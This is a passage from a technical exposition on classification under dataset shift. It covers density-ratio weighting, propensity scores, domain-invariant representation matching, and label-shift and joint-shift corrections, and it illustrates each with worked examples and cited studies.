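Jiao and colleagues show how b affects a classifier trained on a finite sample. Their method learns a summary from labelled source data, estimates the summary's density ratio, and fits a predictor to a different set of source data, weighted by that ratio. The predictor outputs log-odds between −B and B. They measure its performance by the logistic loss, which is log loss written in terms of log-odds.

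If the learned summary is not exactly sufficient, the predictor's loss in the target, averaged over training samples, exceeds the best possible loss by at most

4C + 2Lε + 2Bb + a.

- C measures how easily the class of predictors can fit noise in the weighted sample.
- ε is the average error in the summary's estimated density ratio, and L = log(1 + e^B) is the largest possible loss.
- b is the mismatch.
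- a is the excess loss in the target of the best available predictor based on the summary. It includes the information that the summary has lost.

The mismatch enters the bound because the weights correct only for the shift in T. For log-odds h, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^h) − Yh. With correct weights, the first term has the same average on the source as on the target, since it doesn't involve the label. The second term changes by h times the difference between the source and target class probabilities, which is at most Bb on average. The bound includes this error twice, once for the fitted predictor and once for the predictor the proof compares it with.

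With suitable model classes, more data can reduce C and ε, but not b if the summary stays the same. But the term 2Bb can greatly overstate the added loss. For X₁ in the four-cell example, b is 0.12, so with B = 3 the term is 0.72, which is more than the loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for everyone. The outdated probabilities add only about 0.035 to the loss in the target.

Jiao and colleagues also bound b itself when the learned summary is close to a sufficient one. If the true log-odds change by at most K for each unit of change in the sufficient summary, then

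b ≤ ½ × K × (largest density ratio) × (average distance between the two summaries in the source).

Dimension is a problem again here because the largest density ratio can be very large when there are many features. In the example with 20 features, it is about 376,000, so with K = 1, guaranteeing a mismatch below 0.05 would require an average distance of less than 0.0000003.

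## Can unlabelled target data replace sufficiency?

Unlabelled target data can replace sufficiency when there is a single target. A sufficient summary is safe for every shift that the source covers, but a hospital that adopts a practice's stroke rates faces only one shift. The hospital already has its patients' features and can use them to estimate the density ratio r. A summary that determines r is safe for that hospital, even if it loses information about the label.

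A popular family of methods instead uses the same data to remove everything that differs between the two populations. This can improve predictions in some conditions but does not guarantee valid class probabilities.

### Keeping everything that shifts

Suppose r(X) = h(T) for some function h. Then r comes out of both averages in the formula for the target class probability:

Q(Y=1 | T) = E_P[r(X) η(X) | T] / E_P[r(X) | T]

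= h(T) E_P[η(X) | T] / h(T) = P(Y=1 | T).

Tasche proves the same fact as a lemma about information sets.

Since r(X) determines itself, it is a valid one-number summary for this target, no matter how many features there are. In the four-cell example, X₂ carries the same information as r(X), and its source rates give the correct class prior of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

The class probability η(X) is a valid summary for one label in every covered target, while r(X) is a valid summary in one target for every label that satisfies covariate shift. Among cases with the same r, the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, so any function of the features has the same average in both. The sum X₁ + X₂ is sufficient for the original label but gave the wrong probability of bleeding, the second label introduced earlier. X₂ gives valid probabilities for both labels in this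 target.

A summary works for every label in a single target only if it determines r. If it does not, it fails for a label with class probability r/(1 + r). This probability rises with r, so wherever r varies among cases with the same summary value, the two have positive covariance and the class probability given the summary changes between source and target.

### Propensity scores and prognostic scores

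Causal inference has used this idea for decades. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, consider studies that do not assign treatment at random, so treated and untreated people may differ systematically. Their propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with features x receives the treatment. They call a function b(x) a balancing score if treated and untreated people with the same value of b have the same distribution of features.

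They prove that b is a balancing score if and only if e(x) is a function of b(x). If two people share a value of b but have different propensity scores, then among everyone with that value, people like the one with the higher score make up a larger share of the treated than of the untreated. The full features are the finest balancing score, and the propensity score is the coarsest.

If target cases are the treated group and source cases are the untreated group, the propensity score in an equal mixture of the two is r/(1 + r), which is the probability that Moreo's second classifier estimates. The propensity score and r therefore determine each other.

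A prognostic score summarizes how the features relate to the outcome rather than to the treatment. *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) shows that causal conclusions given such a score are as valid as those given all the features. For a yes-or-no label, the prognostic score corresponds to a sufficient summary. Estimating it requires outcomes, whereas estimating a propensity score requires only features and treatment status.

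In *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) place the two kinds of score at opposite ends of one family. They show that the bias from replacing the features with a summary T is the source average of Cov(m(X), r(X) | T), where m(X) is the expected outcome without treatment. This is the numerator of the gap identity, averaged over T. They call any summary with zero bias a deconfounding score. Only the total bias must be zero, so errors at different values of T may cancel.

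One of their examples contains summaries that determine neither η nor r but are still valid at every value. Suppose the source features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The expected outcome depends on one weighted sum of the features (the outcome sum), r depends on another (the shift sum), and the summary is a third. Their condition for zero bias then holds exactly when the product of the summary's correlations with the outcome sum and the shift sum equals the correlation between those two sums. If that correlation is 0.75, a summary whose correlation with each sum is 0.866 works, since 0.866² ≈ 0.75. The two sums are then independent given the summary, so the covariance is zero at every value.

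### What it costs to keep the shift

The propensity score has the worst overlap in this example, and the prognostic score has the best. Clivio and colleagues measure overlap by the second moment of the summary's density ratio, with smaller values meaning better overlap. A summary that determines r has the same second moment as the full features. In the earlier example with 20 slightly shifted features, the second moment would still be 119, and the source would still contain few of the kinds of cases most common in the target.

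Clivio and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 people and 1,000 features, of which 20 affected both treatment and outcome. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of treatment effect estimates from regressing the outcome on each summary. These results are for the setting with low overlap, a strong outcome signal and a true treatment effect of zero.

| Features used in the regression | Suitable outcome model | Unsuitable outcome model |
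|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.26 | 5.16 |
| Estimated propensity score | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Score midway between the two | 0.46 | 3.65 |
| Estimated prognostic score | 0.89 | 4.86 |

The model used to estimate the propensity score was suitable in both columns. An unsuitable outcome model caused errors in the prognostic score but not in the propensity score. When both models were suitable, the midway score performed best, probably because it combined information from the two.

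To use r as a summary, a developer has to estimate it from all the features, which is the high-dimensional problem that summaries were meant to avoid. But the estimate only has to separate cases with different density ratios, so grouping cases by estimated propensity requires less precision than weighting by r, which magnifies small errors in propensities close to 1.

The density ratio may also be a poor predictor. Suppose the hospital's patients differ from the practice's only in where they live, and address is unrelated to stroke. The ratio then depends on address alone, and the stroke rate is the same at every value of the ratio, so the rates are valid but cannot help a doctor decide whom to treat. A second hospital with a different mix of patients would also need its own density ratio.

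Adding a predictive score to the density ratio r can fix poor prediction. Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem implies that any summary that includes the propensity score is also a balancing score, so the pair (stroke score, r) is valid for the target and predicts at least as well as the stroke score alone. The pair distinguishes the two men with a stroke score of 2, because their density ratios were 1.6 and 0.4.

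The pair also tolerates some error in r. Suppose a developer combines a score S with an estimate r̂ of the density ratio. The bound from the previous section then gives

b ≤ √(lost Brier score of S) × √(E_P[(r − r̂)²]).

If the Brier score of S is 0.01 worse than that of the full features and r̂ has a root mean squared error of 0.5, the average error in the target is at most √0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bound is a product, so a more accurate S allows a less accurate r̂, and vice versa.

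A developer can check whether a summary T captures the shift by training two classifiers to separate source from target cases, one using only T and the other using T and all the features. If the second does better, T has missed part of the shift. This is again a test of conditional independence, so Shah and Peters's result limits what it can establish, but it can use every unlabelled record. It cannot check whether covariate shift holds, because that depends on the target's labels.

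### Strata of supernovae

In *Stratified Learning*, Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on simulated supernovae. Astronomers use type Ia supernovae to measure cosmic distances, but they can confirm the type of only a small, unusually bright subset of all supernovae. The source had 1,102 supernovae with known types, and the target had 20,216 others. Type Ia made up 51% of the source and 23% of the target.

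Autenrieth and colleagues estimated the propensity score from 102 features, whereas an earlier method used only two, distance and brightness. They divided all the cases into five equal strata, or groups with similar scores, citing an older result that five strata remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. Because the data were simulated, they could compare the share of type Ia between source and target within each stratum.

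| Features used for the propensity score | Stratum | Type Ia in source | Type Ia in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 102 | 2 | 23% | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 34% |
| 2 | 2 | 82% | 24% |

Within each stratum, the class probability was almost the same in both populations with 102 features, but not with two. Autenrieth and colleagues could also detect the problem without target labels, by comparing the types that a model predicted in the source and the target. In stratum 2, the model based on two features predicted 53% type Ia in the target and 82% in the source. The model based on 102 features predicted 25% in the target and 23% in the source.

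The other three strata contained 12,766 target cases, or 63% of the target, but only 24 source cases. That is too few to estimate class probabilities reliably in these strata, so Autenrieth and colleagues added the source cases from stratum 2 to make predictions there.

They then trained a separate classifier on the source cases in each stratum, using all the features. The probability that the model ranks a random type Ia supernova above a random one of another type rose from 0.902 with no adjustment to 0.958 with strata. The best method that weighted source cases by an estimate of r reached 0.923, and a model trained on a random sample of labelled target cases reached 0.972. These figures measure only ranking, so the individual probabilities could still be wrong. *StratLearn-z* (2024) used the method to estimate the redshifts of galaxies, and again found that the features were approximately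 balanced within strata under a strong shift.

### Removing everything that shifts

To learn a domain-invariant representation, which has the same distribution in source and target, methods usually choose a representation T and a classifier f to minimize

source error of f(T) + α × distance between the distributions of T in source and target,

where α sets the weight of the second term. The source error requires labels, but the distance can be estimated from features alone.

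Many of these methods measure the distance with a second classifier, the discriminator, which uses T to predict which population a case came from. Training adjusts T to make this prediction harder. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) adds the discriminator's accuracy in one population to its accuracy in the other. The highest possible total is 1 if the discriminator can do no better than chance and 2 if it can separate the populations perfectly. The amount above 1 is called the H-divergence.

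Deng and colleagues want predictions that carry over between hospitals. A model of tumour recurrence developed at one research hospital will usually perform less well at another, where the patients and methods of collecting data differ. They take a technique for hiding sex or race in a representation and use it to hide which hospital the data came from. They hope that whatever still predicts the label will do so at every hospital.

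The usual justification is a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues:

target error ≤ source error + d + λ.

Here d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on the source population and how often it disagrees on the target population. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. The method minimizes the first two terms, but calculating λ requires target labels.

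Matching can also increase λ. Johansson and colleagues prove that limiting classifiers to those that use only T can never increase d or decrease λ. So the terms a developer can observe may improve while λ, which is unobservable, gets worse.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this happens. Source cases are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −1/2. Target cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. A classifier that labels everything between −1/2 and 3/2 positive makes no errors in either population, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value leaves both populations spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But positive cases are now above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. At each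 point, any classifier is therefore wrong in exactly one population, so its two error rates add up to 1 and λ is 1.

### What matching leaves uncontrolled

The populations in that example do not overlap, but matching can also fail when the source covers the target. In the four-cell example, X₁ has the same distribution in both populations, but the class probabilities given X₁ still rise by 0.12.

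In terms of the gap identity, matching ensures that E_P[r | T] = 1 at every value of T. This makes the divisor 1 but does nothing to the covariance. It also makes the hidden part of the shift as large as possible:

E_P[Var_P(r | T)] = E_P[r²] − 1.

A summary that determines r reduces this quantity to zero. A matched summary maximizes it, so the error bound depends only on how close the summary is to sufficient.

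If the class prior differs between the populations, no matched summary can have valid class probabilities. Suppose one did. Then

Q(Y=1) = E_Q[P(Y=1 | T)] = E_P[P(Y=1 | T)] = P(Y=1),

where the first step uses validity and the second uses matching. In the four-cell example the class priors are 0.50 and 0.62, so every summary fails at least one of the two requirements.

Equal class priors are not enough either. In the original square example from Johansson and colleagues, where the sign of the second coordinate determines the label, each coordinate is perfectly matched across the two populations and predicts every source label correctly. The objective is therefore zero for both coordinates, although a classifier that fits the source is always right in the target if it uses the second coordinate and always wrong if it uses the first. (The paper's printed indices attribute both results to the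 second coordinate.) The example satisfies the assumption that some matched representation predicts perfectly in both populations, but the developer cannot tell which one does.

### When class frequencies differ

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any method that matches representations when class frequencies differ. As *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) states it, if the features determine the label,

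source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_T)².

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the class frequencies in the two populations, and d_T is the same distance between the distributions of T. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_T. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that better matching then means a worse total error. Strictly, better matching raises the minimum total error, and the actual error can still fall if it was well above that minimum. The paper proposes a different assumption, generalized label shift, that allows class frequencies to change.

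For supernova frequencies of 51% in the source and 23% in the target, a perfect match in the distribution of T gives a lower bound of only about 3% on the sum of the two error rates. Simple counting gives a bound of 28%. With a perfect match, any classifier based on T labels the same fraction of cases positive in both populations. Its error rate in each population is at least the difference between that fraction and the true supernova frequency, and these two differences add up to at least 28 percentage points. A classifier with no source errors would therefore mislabel at least 28% of target cases.

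If the distributions of T in the two populations don't match exactly, the fraction of positive predictions can differ between the populations by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. The minimum total error falls by at most that distance.

### Requiring coverage instead of a match

Johansson and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need the source and target distributions to be equal. If the source has enough cases everywhere the target does, weighting can correct for different frequencies. They illustrate this with two invented problems. The source covers the whole target in the first but misses a substantial part of it in the second. Yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, is smaller for the second. Their own measure counts only how much the target probability exceeds the source probability in regions where the source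 is sparse. It is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

Their bound on the average loss in the target has three terms:

1. The source loss, weighted by the density ratio of T wherever the source has enough data.
2. The lack of coverage, multiplied by the largest possible loss.
3. The change in average target loss when the target's class probabilities given T replace the source's.

The first two terms can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The third cannot, but it is zero if the class probabilities given T are valid. The bound therefore doesn't require a match, but it still requires a summary that is valid in the target. Johansson and colleagues suspect that the third term is smaller when a representation is closer to being invertible, so they suggest penalizing representations from which the original features cannot be reconstructed.

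They tested matching on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which places the same digits over random photographs. In earlier experiments with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, networks that used only source data classified more than 55% of target images correctly. Adding unlabelled target images raised this to more than 80%, and training with target labels gave more than 95%. Matching helped even though the source did not cover the target.

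Johansson and colleagues then removed whole digits from the target while keeping all ten in the source. When both populations came from MNIST, the source covered the target, so ordinary training on the source should have worked well, but the error of matching rose steadily as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, matching helped when the class frequencies differed only slightly, but as they removed more digits it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

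They also held the matched representations fixed and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The refitted network performed almost as well as one trained entirely on the target, so the representation had kept nearly all the information needed to recognize the target's digits. The relation between representation and label that the network had learned from the source did not hold on the target.

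### When matching is sound

Some researchers who developed matching methods recognized that matching needs further assumptions. Tasche recounts that Gong and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a representation can have the same distribution in both populations without having even similar class probabilities. According to Zhao and colleagues, Gong's group showed how to correct for changes in both the class frequencies and the features within each class, if the changes within classes follow certain parametric forms.

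In 2022, He et al. proposed a stronger definition of invariance. It requires the representation to be sufficient in both populations and to have the same joint distribution with the label in both. These conditions imply covariate shift in the full features. Tasche notes that the second condition could be weakened to require only that the class probabilities given the representation agree. Matching is sound under this definition, but a developer cannot check its conditions without target labels, and requiring the same joint distribution rules out any change in the class prior.

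Matching is most plausible when the populations differ in something irrelevant to the label and each class is about equally common in both populations. For example, removing the photographs behind the digits loses no information about which digit is in the image. Clivio and colleagues prove a related result for causal studies: leaving out variables that predict only the treatment improves overlap without introducing bias. In medicine, though, age and disease severity often differ between hospitals and also predict the outcome, so a representation that hides them would lose information needed for the prediction.

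A more recent test provides little support for matching, although the conditions were unfavourable to it. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares ordinary source training with CDAN, an adversarial matching method, on Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office object. The photographs come from Amazon (A), a digital SLR camera (D) and a webcam (W).

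| Source → target | Source training | CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| A → W | 10.1% | 12.1% |
| D → W | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| W → D | 31.3% | 28.3% |
| A → D | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| D → A | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| W → A | 6.0% | 4.7% |

CDAN was less accurate than source training on four of the six tasks, and its average accuracy was 14.7%, against 15.3% for source training. But the networks started from random weights and learned little, given that guessing would score about 3%. The comparison is therefore little evidence about pretrained networks, and it doesn't test whether the class probabilities are valid.

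Several labelled sources can provide information that one source and an unlabelled target cannot. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small set of hidden variables generates the observed features. If the populations differ in enough ways, a learned representation can recover all the hidden variables that help to predict the label. This result requires, among other conditions, more than twice as many populations as hidden variables.

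Even with that representation, we still need to know how to adapt the classifier. Suppose the label is whether a picture shows a horse. In Ng and colleagues' model, a defining feature such as the horse's head is a cause of the label, while a saddle is an effect of it. If only the causes change in frequency, the old class probabilities given the features remain valid. If horses become more common and the features within each class stay the same, those probabilities have to change. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the causes of the label from its effects, because we can't tell which correction to make from a representation that mixes them.

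## What survives a reduction of the features when class frequencies change too?

If only the class frequencies change, the distribution of any summary of the features stays the same within each class, and a short formula updates the class probabilities given the summary. This holds even if the summary is not sufficient. Sufficiency matters again when the features and the class frequencies shift together.

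### Correcting a count

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on patients with chest pain and wants to know what fraction of them are having a heart attack. The classifier's output is a summary of the features, so under label shift it has the same true positive rate (the share of positive cases it labels positive) and false positive rate (the share of negative cases it labels positive) at the hospital as in the source.

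Write a for the true positive rate, b for the false positive rate and q for the hospital's unknown class prior. The share of patients the classifier labels positive is c = aq + b(1 − q), so

q = (c − b) / (a − b).

If a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and the classifier labels 50% of patients positive, then q = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The raw count is also right here, but only because misses and false alarms cancel when half the patients are positive. If the classifier labels 32% positive, the class prior q is 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, and the raw count is 12 percentage points too high.

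This is the confusion-matrix method, also known as adjusted count. Tasche traces research on the problem back at least to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. With more than two classes, the equation becomes a system of linear equations.

The formula can also partly check whether label shift holds. Under label shift, a classifier with these error rates should label between 20% and 80% of patients positive, whatever the class prior. If it labels 90% positive, the formula gives a class prior of 1.17. Unless sampling error explains the excess, label shift does not hold.

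### Updating the class probabilities

Once the hospital has an estimate of q, it can correct the class probabilities given any summary T. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive label given T are the prior odds multiplied by P(T | Y=1)/P(T | Y=0). Label shift keeps that ratio fixed, so only the prior odds change:

target odds given T = source odds given T × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)],

where p is the source's class prior.

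If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, every case's odds quadruple. In the source, half of the patients the classifier labels positive are having a heart attack, so their odds are 1. At the hospital their odds are 4, or a probability of 80%. Among patients it labels negative, the probability rises from 5.9% to 20%.

Saerens and colleagues used the same correction in an expectation maximisation (EM) algorithm that estimates q itself. The algorithm starts from the source's class prior, corrects the class probability of every target case, takes the average as the new estimate of q, and repeats the correction with that estimate. In the example, the successive estimates are 0.20, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.40, and they approach 0.50. The algorithm can use every value of a continuous score, but Moreo notes that its results depend heavily on how well calibrated the source's class probabilities are.

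### What an insufficient summary still costs

The corrected probabilities are right for each value of T, but patients with the same value can still have very different risks. Suppose the class prior in the four-cell example rises from 0.5 to 0.8 through label shift alone. The class probability given X₁ = 0 rises from 0.30 to 0.63, which is correct for that group. But the probability given both features is 0.31 in cell (0, 0) and 0.80 in cell (0, 1), and a doctor who sees only X₁ cannot tell patients in these two cells apart.

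A poor summary also makes the estimate of q less precise, as Tasche mentions in a footnote. With 1,000 patients, half of them labelled positive, the standard error of c is about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by a − b gives q a standard error of 2.6 points if a and b are 0.8 and 0.2, but 16 points if they are 0.55 and 0.45. The weaker classifier would need 36 times as many patients to match the stronger one's precision, and errors in the estimates of a and b add to the uncertainty. If the classifier uses only the last digit of the file number, a equals b and the formula divides by zero.

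### Estimating the class prior under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of features within each class can change, so a classifier's error rates can change. In the four-cell example, a classifier that labels a case positive when X₂ = 1 has true and false positive rates of 0.70 and 0.30 in the source but 0.90 and 0.63 in the target. Its raw count, the share of target cases it labels positive, is 0.80. The adjusted count is (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 1.25. The true class prior is 0.62, so the adjustment makes the error larger. The same happens in Tasche's example with two normal distributions, where the raw count is 0.93, the adjusted count is 1.28 and the true class prior is 0.76.

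Averaging η(X) over the target gives the correct class frequencies. Researchers call this probabilistic classify and count, and Tasche describes two practical problems with it. Card and Smith found that poorly calibrated class probabilities lead to poor estimates. Storkey pointed out that many target cases may lie where the source has few, which makes the estimate of η least reliable for those cases. Weighting the source cases by the density ratio can reduce the second problem, but it complicates the estimation.

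Under label shift, averaging the source's class probabilities gives the wrong class prior. In the heart attack example, the average is 0.28, which is also the EM algorithm's estimate after its first step, but the true prior is 0.50. The same unlabelled patients give an estimate of 0.28 if we assume that the class probabilities given the classifier's output stay fixed, and 0.50 if we assume that the classifier's error rates stay fixed.

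Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is right. Covariate shift is compatible with any distribution of target features that the source covers. Label shift requires the target's features to be a mixture of the source's two within-class distributions, so the data can sometimes rule it out, but a good fit does not show that it is true.

### Probing

In 2022, Tasche proposed another way to estimate the class prior under covariate shift. It adapts probing, Langford and Zadrozny's method of averaging many yes-or-no classifiers, which came up earlier as a way to recover η. The procedure has six steps:

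1. Choose closely spaced thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ between 0 and 1, and set t₀ = 0.
2. For each threshold t, train a classifier on the source to minimize (1 − t) × P(missed positive) + t × P(false alarm). The ideal classifier labels a case positive when η(x) is above t.
3. Give each case a score Z. To compute it, add up the widths tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ for all the classifiers that label the case positive.
4. If the rule "Z is above tⱼ" has a lower loss than the classifier for tⱼ, replace the classifier with that rule.
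5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no replacement lowers the loss.
6. Multiply each width by the share of target cases that its classifier labels positive, and add up the results. The total is the estimated class prior.

With ideal classifiers, Z is η rounded down to the next threshold. In the four-cell example, thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 turn class probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 into scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The estimated class prior is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, compared with a true value of 0.62. Thresholds 0.01 apart give an estimate of 0.61.

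Probing lets a developer use ordinary classification software, and step 4 can repair individual classifiers that are inconsistent with the others. However, Tasche wrote in 2022 that probing had not yet been thoroughly tested as a way to estimate class priors, and Moreo's 2025 comparison of methods did not include it.

### An experimental comparison

Moreo studied three tasks: calibrating a classifier's probabilities for the target, estimating the target's class prior, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on the target. A perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. For example, the average of perfectly calibrated probabilities is the class prior. Conversely, we can calibrate a score by applying a perfect estimator of class priors separately to the cases at each score value. Moreo used these links to adapt methods from each task to the others, then compared them under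 both kinds of shift.

To simulate covariate shift, Moreo used reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Moreo trained three language models to separate positive from negative reviews on one site, then tested them on 100 samples of 250 reviews, with the source shifting gradually from that site to another. There were six pairs of training and target sites. The label shift experiments used ten tabular datasets and four types of classifier. Each combination of dataset and classifier had 100 test samples of 250 cases, with the share of positive cases chosen at random between 0 and 1.

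Under label shift, the methods designed for it estimated class priors best. In one dataset, where only 2.1% of cases were positive, the raw count from a logistic regression classifier was off by 34 percentage points on average, while a version of adjusted count that uses average scores was off by 3.4 points.

Under simulated covariate shift, the ranking almost reversed. The raw count beat three methods designed for label shift, and averaging the class probabilities did better still. TransCal, a calibration method based on density ratios, did best, although it had the worst average rank of the 13 methods under label shift.

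TransCal did well in the covariate shift experiments, but they do not show how well it works when covariate shift changes the class prior, which is when a hospital would most need a new estimate. All three review datasets are half positive, and Moreo sampled from them at random, so the true class prior stayed close to 50% however strong the shift. Always estimating 50% would have given an average error of only about 2.5 points. In the label shift experiments, the same estimate would have been off by about 25 points, and TransCal's errors were typically around 20.

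The other two tasks produced less predictable results:

- **Calibration.** Under covariate shift, none of the four specialized calibration methods beat Platt scaling, a standard method that uses only source data. Methods adapted from the other two tasks did best. Under label shift, the leaders were the EM algorithm and a new method that matches histograms of scores.
- **Accuracy prediction.** In the dataset with 2.1% positive cases, again with logistic regression, the classifier's source accuracy differed from its target accuracy by 33 points on average. LEAP, a method that solves equations based on label shift, reduced the error to 3 points. Under covariate shift, LEAP was no better than using the source accuracy.

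One method, Difference of Confidence, did reasonably well on all three tasks under both shifts. It learns from artificial validation samples how changes in a classifier's confidence relate to changes in its accuracy. In the label shift experiments, Moreo varied the class frequencies in those samples, so the method had some advance information about the kind of shift. Moreo concludes that developers need to be fairly sure which kind of shift they face before choosing a method.

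### Factorizable joint shift

Two populations can differ in both ways at once. He and colleagues proposed an assumption that covers this case, called factorizable joint shift. It concerns the joint density ratio, which is the density ratio for combinations of features and label. The assumption is that this ratio is a product of two functions:

dQ/dP(x, y) = h(x) g(y).

The shift is a covariate shift if g is constant and a label shift if h is constant. Tasche extends a result by Dong and colleagues by showing that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

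With two classes, h cancels when we divide the density ratio for positive labels by the one for negative labels. The odds of a positive label given X therefore change by the same factor, g(1)/g(0), for every case. Factorizable joint shift is thus a special case of the posterior drift discussed earlier, in which the curve f multiplies the odds by a constant.

A sufficient summary preserves factorizable joint shift. The joint density ratio for T and Y is the source average of the full ratio among cases with the same summary value and label:

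E_P[h(X) g(Y) | T, Y] = g(Y) E_P[h(X) | T, Y].

If T is sufficient, X and Y are independent given T, so the average on the right depends only on T. The ratio is then a function of T times a function of Y, with the same g as before.

If a summary is insufficient, the odds given that summary can change by different factors at different values of it. In the earlier example where the odds double in all four cells and the cells remain equally common, the odds given X₁ alone rise by a factor of 1.72 when X₁ = 0 and 1.79 when X₁ = 1, so no single correction works for both.

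Unlabelled data can't determine the class prior under factorizable joint shift, because the assumption is too flexible. Tasche reports that, with two classes, any combination of target features and class prior is consistent with some factorizable joint shift. In the heart attack example, leaving the odds unchanged gives a class prior of 0.28, multiplying them by 4 gives 0.50, and multiplying them by 16 gives 0.72. All three fit the observation that the classifier labels half of the hospital's patients positive.

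A developer therefore needs another source of information or a further assumption. If an outside source supplies the target's class prior, the developer can solve for the factor. Alternatively, the developer can assume that the factor equals the change in the prior odds, as it does under label shift, and then estimate the class prior with the EM algorithm. Tasche points out that the corrected class probabilities can be right even if the features don't fit label shift exactly, because a further covariate shift can account for the remaining difference without changing those probabilities.

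### Generalized label shift

Generalized label shift assumes that some representation T has the same distribution within each class in both populations, although the full features may not. For example, suppose the features are images of handwritten digits over photographs, and the second population has more sevens and different backgrounds. The images of each digit then look different, but the digit's shape may have the same distribution as before. If so, a representation that keeps only the shape satisfies label shift.

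If T is also sufficient in both populations, and the source covers the target for features and labels together, the full features satisfy factorizable joint shift. With two classes, the argument is short. Let k be the ratio of the target's prior odds to the source's. Then

target odds given X = target odds given T = k × source odds given T = k × source odds given X.

The first and last steps use sufficiency in the target and the source, and the middle step uses label shift in T. The odds given X therefore change by the same factor for every case. Tasche proves the result for any kind of label, including numerical labels, and shows that factorizable joint shift in T would be enough.

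Tasche concludes that looking for the representation may be unnecessary. Representation learning is meant to preserve predictive power, so a good representation should be at least approximately sufficient. In that case, a developer could run the EM algorithm on the full features instead. The algorithm uses only each target case's class probability under the source distribution, which is the same given X as given a sufficient T, so it produces the same class prior from either.

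This avoids the risk of learning a representation that matches the two populations in the wrong way, but the developer has to estimate η from all the features. The argument also depends on sufficiency in the target, which nobody can check without target labels. If sevens appear mostly on grass in the source and mostly on sand in the target, the background carries information about the label in both populations, and the shape alone may not be sufficient in either. The odds given the whole image could then change by different factors for different backgrounds.

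### Sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues proposed a different mixed assumption, sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features shift together. Let S be those few features. The assumption is that the remaining features keep their distribution among cases with the same label and the same value of S:

P(X | Y, S) = Q(X | Y, S).

Tasche suggests the example of an infection test whose error rates may differ between two populations overall but are the same in both for patients of the same sex and similar age. The confusion-matrix method then works within each such group of patients.

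In this invented example, half of the source patients are under 65, and 10% of each age group are infected. The test has the same error rates within each group in both populations.

| Age group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of target | Positive tests in target | Estimated share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 20% | 18% | (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 10% |
| 65 and over | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 44% | (0.44 − 0.4)/0.2 = 20% |

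The overall infection rate in the target is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. In the source as a whole, 75% of infected patients and 25% of uninfected patients test positive. Since 38.8% of target patients test positive, ignoring age would give an incorrect estimate of (0.388 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or about 28%.

If sparse joint shift holds for S, it also holds for any larger set of features that includes S. A developer who is unsure whether sex matters as well as age can therefore include both, but each group will then have fewer patients and the estimates will be less precise. Removing a feature from S is riskier, as the example shows.

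Label shift is the special case of sparse joint shift in which S is empty, so it implies sparse joint shift for every choice of S. Tasche proposes using this to check for label shift, since under label shift the estimates with and without grouping should agree, apart from sampling error. In the example, the estimates are 18% and 28%, which would count against label shift.

Sparse joint shift also still holds after any reduction of the other features, as long as the summary keeps S, the features that shift along with the labels. The summary does not have to be sufficient. The odds of a positive label change by a factor that is the same for all cases with the same value of S.

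Neither covariate shift nor sparse joint shift implies the other. The two assumptions coincide if S also captures the entire shift in the features, meaning that P(X | S) = Q(X | S), and if some classifier can distinguish the classes at every value of S.

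## Can a sufficient summary be learned from data?

A method can learn a sufficient summary from labelled source data if the class probability η has a simple enough form, for example if it depends on only a few weighted sums of the features. Without such an assumption, learning a summary is about as hard as estimating η from all the features. The most detailed theory for covariate shift assumes that the learned summary is sufficient, and proves it only in one very simple model. Many developers instead take a summary from a large pretrained network. These summaries often keep enough information to classify target data accurately, even when the classifier learned on the source does badly there.

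### A few weighted sums

Sufficient dimension reduction is the branch of statistics that looks for weighted sums of the features that are sufficient together. For a yes-or-no label, it assumes that

η(x) = g(β₁·x, …, β_d·x)

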